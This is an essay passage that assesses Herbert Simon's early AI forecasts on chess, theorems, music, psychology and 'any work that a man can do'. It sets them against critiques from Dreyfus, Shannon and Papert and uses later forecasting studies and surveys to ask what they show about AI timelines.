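The music forecast changed in the same way. The printed version required critics to accept the music as having considerable aesthetic value, but in 1994 Simon remembered predicting music "of aesthetic interest". He had tested this by playing several professional musicians recordings of the *Illiac Suite* and the *Computer Cantata*, which Lejaren Hiller and colleagues had composed by computer at Illinois. He did not tell the musicians what the music was, and they said they found it aesthetically interesting.

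Hiding the source was sensible, because it kept the musicians' opinions of computers out of their verdict. But the forecast was that critics would find considerable value in a computer's music, and Simon's evidence was only that a few musicians he had picked found a piece interesting. He had told his 1957 audience that a competent judge already found the ILLIAC's music interesting, so if that were enough, the forecast would have been true when he made it. Simon offered no evidence that by 1967 any computer had written music that critics valued more highly than that.

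Checking the psychology forecast would require counting the theories in use around 1967 to see whether more than half were programs, or descriptions of how programs behave. Nobody seems to have done this, but Gigerenzer and Goldstein's history of the period makes it fairly clear that the forecast failed. They went through the annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, whose co-founder George Miller was sympathetic to Simon's approach, and found few papers on computer simulation in the 1960s. The center used its computer to run experiments. In 1965–66 the computer was in use for an average of 83 hours a week, including 56 hours of debugging and maintenance. As late as 1969 the center had not simulated any thinking on it.

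Simon did not do much better at his own university, Carnegie. From about 1961 he, Newell and a colleague had money for simulation research across the cognitive side of the psychology department. They tried to recruit its younger members, but Simon recalled that most of them "did not become believers". The approach spread in the 1970s, and Simon estimated that the number of Carnegie researchers using it doubled or tripled between about 1973 and 1979.

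The second half of the forecast could cover much of this later work. A psychologist who describes memory as a store of limited size, with separate steps for storage and retrieval, is arguably describing the characteristics of a program. But that description would be hard to apply to most of psychology, which also includes the study of personality, social behaviour and mental illness. A Lumen Learning textbook ranks theories by formality, from simple verbal descriptions to equations and computer programs. In 1994 Simon conceded that "we could quibble about the word most", but that word made the forecast bold. Without it, he would have predicted only that some psychologists would write their theories as programs, which he and Newell were already doing.

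### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon's most quoted forecast comes from a 1960 essay, "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", not from the 1957 address. He wrote the essay for a volume marking the tenth anniversary of Carnegie's business school. The editors wanted to know what the corporation would be like in 1985. Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do".

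That puts the deadline in 1980. Simon reprinted the essay in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), and people who find the sentence there often date it to 1965. AGIRecord, for example, lists it as a prediction made in 1965 for 1985. The mistake is easy to miss because the essay was about 1985.

Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early AI forecasts to their sources, reprints the passage around the sentence. In that passage, Simon distinguishes what machines could technically do from which jobs people would still have. Those jobs would depend on comparative advantage, the economic principle that work should go to whoever is relatively better at it, even if someone else is better at everything.

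Simon's example was a computer that does arithmetic a thousand times as fast as a bookkeeper but takes dictation only a hundred times as fast as a stenographer. A firm with limited computer time should use it for bookkeeping, where each hour replaces ten times as much human work, and leave dictation to people. Simon concluded that bookkeepers would become a smaller share of employees and stenographers a larger one, even though the computer was faster at both jobs.

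The argument depends on computer time being limited. When a firm can buy as much as it wants, stenographers will keep the work only if 100 hours of their time cost no more than one hour of computer time. Comparative advantage can therefore predict which jobs people would keep, but it does not guarantee that those jobs would pay enough to live on.

Simon expected people to keep the jobs done in rough and unpredictable surroundings. He listed some manual work, operating equipment such as earth-moving machines, some problem solving that nobody had reduced to a routine, and face-to-face services. Fewer people would do an organisation's daily work, and more would maintain the system that did it. He also thought that the brain would be easier to replace than the body. He wrote that it would be surprising if machines did not match the brain's ability to solve problems and handle information within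 ten years, but that they were much further from replacing "the eyes, the hands, and the legs".

The economist Richard Langlois concluded in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002) that the essay's predictions "hold up remarkably well", and that Simon had clearly foreseen the service economy forty years ahead. Langlois added that the pattern should last because it is usually cheaper to simplify a machine's surroundings, as the railway companies did when they laid track across rough country, than to build a machine that copes with anything. Machines therefore take over the predictable work, and people do the rest.

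Simon deserves credit for this, but it does not support the claim about "any work". People would end up repairing equipment, managing exceptions and serving customers if machines could do everything and comparative advantage divided up the jobs, but they would end up with much the same jobs if machines could not do them. By 2002 the second explanation was closer to the truth. Langlois himself pointed out that taking an egg out of a refrigerator was easy for a person and hard for a robot arm.

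The technical claim failed because it covered all work, and in 1980 there were a great many jobs that machines could not do. The claim was about what machines would be able to do, whether or not anyone used them, so Simon could not defend it by saying that employers had preferred to hire people. Five more years would not have made it true. The successful AI programs of the mid-1980s were expert systems, which applied specialists' rules to one narrow task. One of the best known, R1, worked out the configuration of customers' computer orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation. It was valuable to the company, but it could not do any other job there.

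The claim is still not true, but machines are now much closer to it. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of them. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. The index covers only remote computer work, so it leaves out the digging, repairing and face-to-face service that Simon expected to remain human the longest.

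Near the end of his life, Simon still thought well of the 1957 forecasts. When William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Buffalo, asked where the chess forecast had appeared, Simon emailed him the reference and called the four forecasts "a highly successful exercise in futurology" (Rapaport and Simon 1998). He said that in the same position he would make them all again, for the same reasons. As printed, however, none of them had clearly come true by 1967, and only the chess forecast had clearly done so by the time he wrote.

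## Why were the forecasts early, and what do they show about AI timelines?

Simon had reason to be cautious before he made any of the forecasts. Nine months before his address, he, Newell and Shaw had reported that the Logic Theorist could get past its plateau only with new heuristics. The ten-year deadlines therefore depended on how soon better heuristics would be found, which nobody knew. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) reprints a passage from the following year in which the three wrote that "only moderate extrapolation is required" to get the extra power from existing programs. They were extrapolating from logic and chess, and their chess program still had bugs.

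### What the early critics saw

Richard Bellman, a mathematician at RAND, replied to the printed address in March 1958 with *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell*, which Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* reprints in part. Bellman wrote that anyone who wanted to be a prophet with honour in his own time should follow the Principle of Optimism: "Never make negative predictions." He was joking about the incentive to make bold promises, which attract attention at once and fail only years later. Patrick Winston of MIT admitted in 1982 that when money for AI was scarce, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Simon seems to have believed his forecasts, though, since he still defended them forty years later, and we can't tell from a forecaster's incentives whether a particular forecast is wrong.

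Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, had technical reasons for doubt, which Muehlhauser reprints at length. Shannon told a panel in 1961 that a computer can imitate any machine that people can describe exactly, but that nobody could describe the brain that way. He thought that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a new type of computer, in which no single component had a simple job, and that such a computer would be very hard to invent. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

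Shannon was right about how far off artificial intelligence was, but less so about how it would be achieved. Over the next ten or twenty years, he expected remarkable advances from heuristic programming but little from simulated networks of neurons, which then had a few thousand units at most. Yet the computer he described, one without simple components, is a fair description of the neural networks that later succeeded, although they run on ordinary digital machines.

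At the same panel, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, offered to bet that an IBM 704 with the right program could read print faster than a person. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs and said he was no expert on computers, asked how long he would have to wait. A machine may be capable of something decades before anyone works out how to program it, so Minsky could be right about the 704 without knowing when someone would write the program.

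### Dreyfus and the limits of search

Hubert Dreyfus's report for RAND was the most detailed early critique. He began with the field's record, which he saw as early success followed by unexpected difficulty. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. Machines were not doing so by 1963. Government agencies had also spent about $16 million on machine translation in ten years without getting a good translator. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had reviewed that work, explained that researchers had quickly solved many problems and thought they were nearly finished, but had solved the simplest ones first. This probably explains much of Simon's error too. The first programs did several impressive things within a few years, but that pace was little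 indication of how hard the remaining problems were.

Dreyfus then described things that people do and the programs did not. In one transcript, a chess player notices that his opponent's rook is undefended, and only then works through possible moves. Dreyfus called the first step "zeroing in" and the second "counting out". Newell, Shaw and Simon had estimated that a player considers well under 100 positions before a move. Dreyfus argued that this was too few for the player to have found the rook by checking every piece in turn. He thought that cues from all over the board, on the "fringes of consciousness", drew the player's attention to the right area.

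Dreyfus found similar gaps in Newell and Simon's own comparison of GPS with a person solving a logic problem. The person applied both forms of a rule at once, while GPS applied them one at a time. The person also later went back to correct an earlier step, and Newell and Simon conceded that GPS had no mechanism for this. A planning version of GPS ignored inessential changes to an expression, but its programmers had themselves classified eight of the twelve operators as essential and four as inessential. Dreyfus argued that making this distinction was the part that required insight.

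Dreyfus's third argument was about ambiguity. Whether a chess piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is attacking and what stage the game has reached, and some of these depend on which pieces are in danger. A person makes the idea of danger only as precise as the next decision requires. Dreyfus thought a program would have to use a crude definition of danger or a circular one.

He concluded that digital computers would do well at tasks with simple, explicit rules, such as checkers and elementary logic. He thought they would make little progress on their own in chess and none in translation or riddles, which would need "computers of an entirely different sort".

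Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, wrote the fullest reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He objected that Dreyfus took the failure of one procedure as proof that no procedure could work, and that Dreyfus ignored the size of computers. A player has about 30 legal moves in chess and about seven in checkers. Looking six moves ahead therefore means examining about 118,000 sequences in checkers and 729 million in chess, or about 6,200 times as many. About thirteen doublings of computer speed would close that gap.

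Papert also asked whether Dreyfus considered the MIT chess program that had beaten him a significant advance. If it was, his evidence had led him to the wrong conclusion about chess and might do the same for other tasks. If only champion-level play would count, the limit he had set for machines was above what most people can do.

Dreyfus had accused Simon of hiding the difficulties with chess. Papert answered this well by pointing out that Newell, Shaw and Simon had themselves called the chess programs mediocre in 1963. But he wrote that Simon and other leaders of the field were more likely to understate its prospects than to exaggerate them. He dated the draft January 1968, two months after the deadline for the 1957 forecasts.

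Muehlhauser judged that Dreyfus's criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Programs at the time could not reliably pick out what was relevant. Muehlhauser adds that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed by the methods of the time. But Dreyfus also said that progress would need a different sort of machine, and he was wrong. Deep Blue, a digital computer, won at chess mainly by searching through possible moves, and large language models, which also run on digital computers, translate well and handle a great deal of ambiguity.

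AlphaZero, a later chess program from DeepMind, does something like what Dreyfus called zeroing in. Its neural network takes in the whole board and proposes a few promising moves, which the program then examines by search. Course slides from Rose-Hulman, an engineering college in Indiana, compare the patterns in this network to Dreyfus's fringe consciousness. Dreyfus had identified a real gap in the earlier programs, and Papert was right that digital computers could fill it.

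### Why chess seemed to matter so much

Simon put chess first on his list, and many of his colleagues saw the game as a way to study intelligence in general. According to a 1983 history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, quoted by Muehlhauser, the first AI researchers believed that a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour. They expected to isolate these principles in chess as easily as anywhere else, and then apply them to other work.

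The belief that success at chess would carry over to other tasks fitted the theory of heuristic search. If people play chess, prove theorems and run companies by the same kind of selective search, a program that masters one of these should contain much of what the others require. Chess also had fixed rules and a recognized champion, so progress was easy to measure. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that they had built the Logic Theorist to learn how it was possible to prove theorems, discover scientific laws, play chess and understand English prose. Dreyfus objected that these were different kinds of activity, and that success in one did not predict success in the others.

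The argument from chess to general intelligence works only if great chess requires general intelligence. Deep Blue showed that it doesn't, since it played great chess but could not do office work such as drafting a sick-leave policy. People might have doubted the argument in 1957 too, because some brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional. Even if a computer had won the championship on time, that would not have shown that machines were close to doing every kind of work a man can do.

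### What collections of old forecasts can show

Muehlhauser did his study for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know whether past AI hype was a reason to distrust current forecasts. He read or skimmed several histories of the field, traced well-known predictions to their sources, and asked how he would have reacted to them at the time.

He found that the early hype was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially" solved within a generation. The statistician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his date for such a machine to about 1994.

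But popular accounts often exaggerate the hype. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article was unreliable. For example, it called Alan Turing "Ronald". Muehlhauser also thinks people overstate Simon's 1960 forecast. But his reason is comparative advantage, which concerns the jobs people would keep, not what machines would be able to do.

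A 1972 survey suggests that Simon and Minsky were not typical. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, only 27% expected computers to show adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, while 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. Simon's record is therefore not the record of AI experts in general, though some of the respondents' caution may have come from watching the earlier forecasts fail.

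Muehlhauser also examined a collection of 65 published forecasts of human-level AI. Of these, 46 came from three groups: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from people who answered one interviewer's questions in 2011 and 2012. He drew no strong conclusions from the pattern of dates, because many of the forecasters knew one another and people who publish a date may differ from those who do not.

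An earlier study of much the same material, Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), reached a bolder conclusion, that experts did no better than anyone else. It started with 257 predictions, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, or the year by which AI was 50% likely if the forecaster gave probabilities. Predictions were often fifty years apart. About a third of the expert predictions put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as Simon had in 1960, and so did a similar share of the non-expert ones. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala attributed the experts' failure to do better to a lack of feedback, since a forecaster may wait decades to find out whether he was right.

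The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, so the futurist Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016) confirmed the error. When Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by who had made them, 54% of those from researchers working specifically on general AI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, against 27% of those from other AI researchers. The number of predictions is small, but the difference suggests that people who specialise in general AI are the most likely to say it is "about twenty years" away.

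### Correcting the 1960 forecast

Few of the predictions in these collections can be used to measure delay, because human-level AI has not arrived, but two of Simon's 1957 forecasts can. One was about chess, which took 40 years instead of the ten he predicted, or four times as long. The 1960 forecast was that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. If that was too short by the same factor, they will be able to do so in 2040, 80 years after the forecast.

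The theorem forecast has a different factor for each of the three results that could count as satisfying it. Adding the delay in years is just as simple as multiplying by a factor.

| Result counted as success | Years taken instead of 10 | Factor | 1960 forecast multiplied by the factor | 1960 forecast with the delay added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 1997 | 40 | 4.0 | 2040 | 2010 |
| Four-colour theorem, 1976 | 19 | 1.9 | 1998 | 1989 |
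| Robbins's question, 1996 | 39 | 3.9 | 2038 | 2009 |
| Unique Games Conjecture, 2026 | 69 | 6.9 | 2098 | 2039 |

The answers run from 1989 to 2098, and four of the eight dates have already passed. Simon's record doesn't show which row or column to use. The two forecasts also amount to little more than one case, because one man made both on the same evening, based on the same few programs. The method also leaves out the music and psychology forecasts, which have no agreed date of success. Leaving out unfulfilled forecasts makes the typical delay look shorter than it is.

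A 2016 forecast about theorems was too late rather than too early. That year, Katja Grace, who found the error in the 2012 study, surveyed 352 AI researchers. According to Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, their median date for AI to prove new theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal was 2066. AI had done this by October 2026 at the latest, when it proved the Unique Games Conjecture. It took ten years, which is 0.2 times the 50 years the researchers predicted.

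### How people use Simon's forecasts now

AGIRecord lists Simon's Turing Award and Nobel Prize beside his forecast that machines would do any work a man can do, which it marks as incorrect. This implies that even a brilliant insider can be wrong by decades, so confident dates from today's AI companies deserve suspicion. *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?*, from Constructing Modern Knowledge, describes a similar revival of Dreyfus, whom some critics of AI now present as a prophet, and responds with Papert's rebuttal.

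Simon's case shows that knowing the programs well is not enough to get the date right. But a list of failed forecasts cannot show that forecasters are usually too optimistic, because until human-level AI exists, the only forecasts of it that can fail are those that put it too early.

Matthews makes the opposite case in *The AI people have been right a lot*. In 2015, as a journalist at Vox, he criticised charitable donors for worrying about powerful AI, and in 2026 he wrote that he had plainly been wrong. He cites the analysts Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, whose forecasts for 2025 were mostly accurate; they mainly erred by underestimating AI companies' revenue. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and actual investment was on track to reach $650 to $700 billion.

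These are good results, but they are for forecasts one or two years ahead, and Matthews chose the forecasters after seeing how things had turned out. He mentions a counterexample, the Extropians, whose record was poor. Their mailing list was one of the places where the 1990s futurists in Muehlhauser's collection met. Matthews now works for the organisation that commissioned Muehlhauser's study and has long funded work on the risks of AI.

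Grace's surveys are better evidence because she fixed the questions in advance. Alexander graded the 2016 answers on 32 milestones and found that the researchers had placed six too early and six too late. Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, and Alexander counted nine milestones that came sooner than the researchers expected and none that came later. This second count has the opposite flaw to AGIRecord's list. He made it in 2023, before any of the new dates had passed, so no milestone could have been late yet.

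Still, the researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening as early as they did. Well-judged forecasts on 32 milestones should produce about three such surprises at most. Some of the eight had already happened when the researchers answered, and ChatGPT achieved five of the milestones three months later. The typical date had also moved back by three years between the surveys. Alexander suspects that researchers partly choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, no matter when they are asked, which would make them too optimistic when progress is slow and too cautious when it is fast.

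Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes about whether general AI will transform society are mainly about the history and future of technological change, and much less about the technology itself. Arguments that cite Simon fit this description, because two people can agree about what current systems do and still disagree about whether 1957 or 2022 is the better precedent. For forecasts about language models, 2022 seems the closer match, because the systems are of the same kind and the errors are recent. For claims about all human work, Simon's experience is still relevant, because the tasks that remain may again be the hardest ones.

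The dates people give for human-level AI also depend on how the question is worded. A survey might ask when AI will outperform leading professionals in every desk-based occupation, and tell people to assume that this will happen by 2100. The assumption makes the dates earlier. Someone who sees a 20% chance that it will not happen by 2100 ignores that possibility and gives the midpoint of the remaining 80%, which is the year by which he thinks it only 40% likely to have happened. The word "every" makes the dates later, because AI must outperform professionals even in the occupation where that takes longest. In Grace's 2016 survey, the median was 2061 when she asked about machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2138 when she asked about every occupation.

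Simon's record also can't be used to adjust these medians. The earlier median was 45 years from 2016. Multiplying those 45 years by his factor of four moves the date to 2196, while using the same panel's factor of 0.2 for theorems moves it to 2025, which has already passed.
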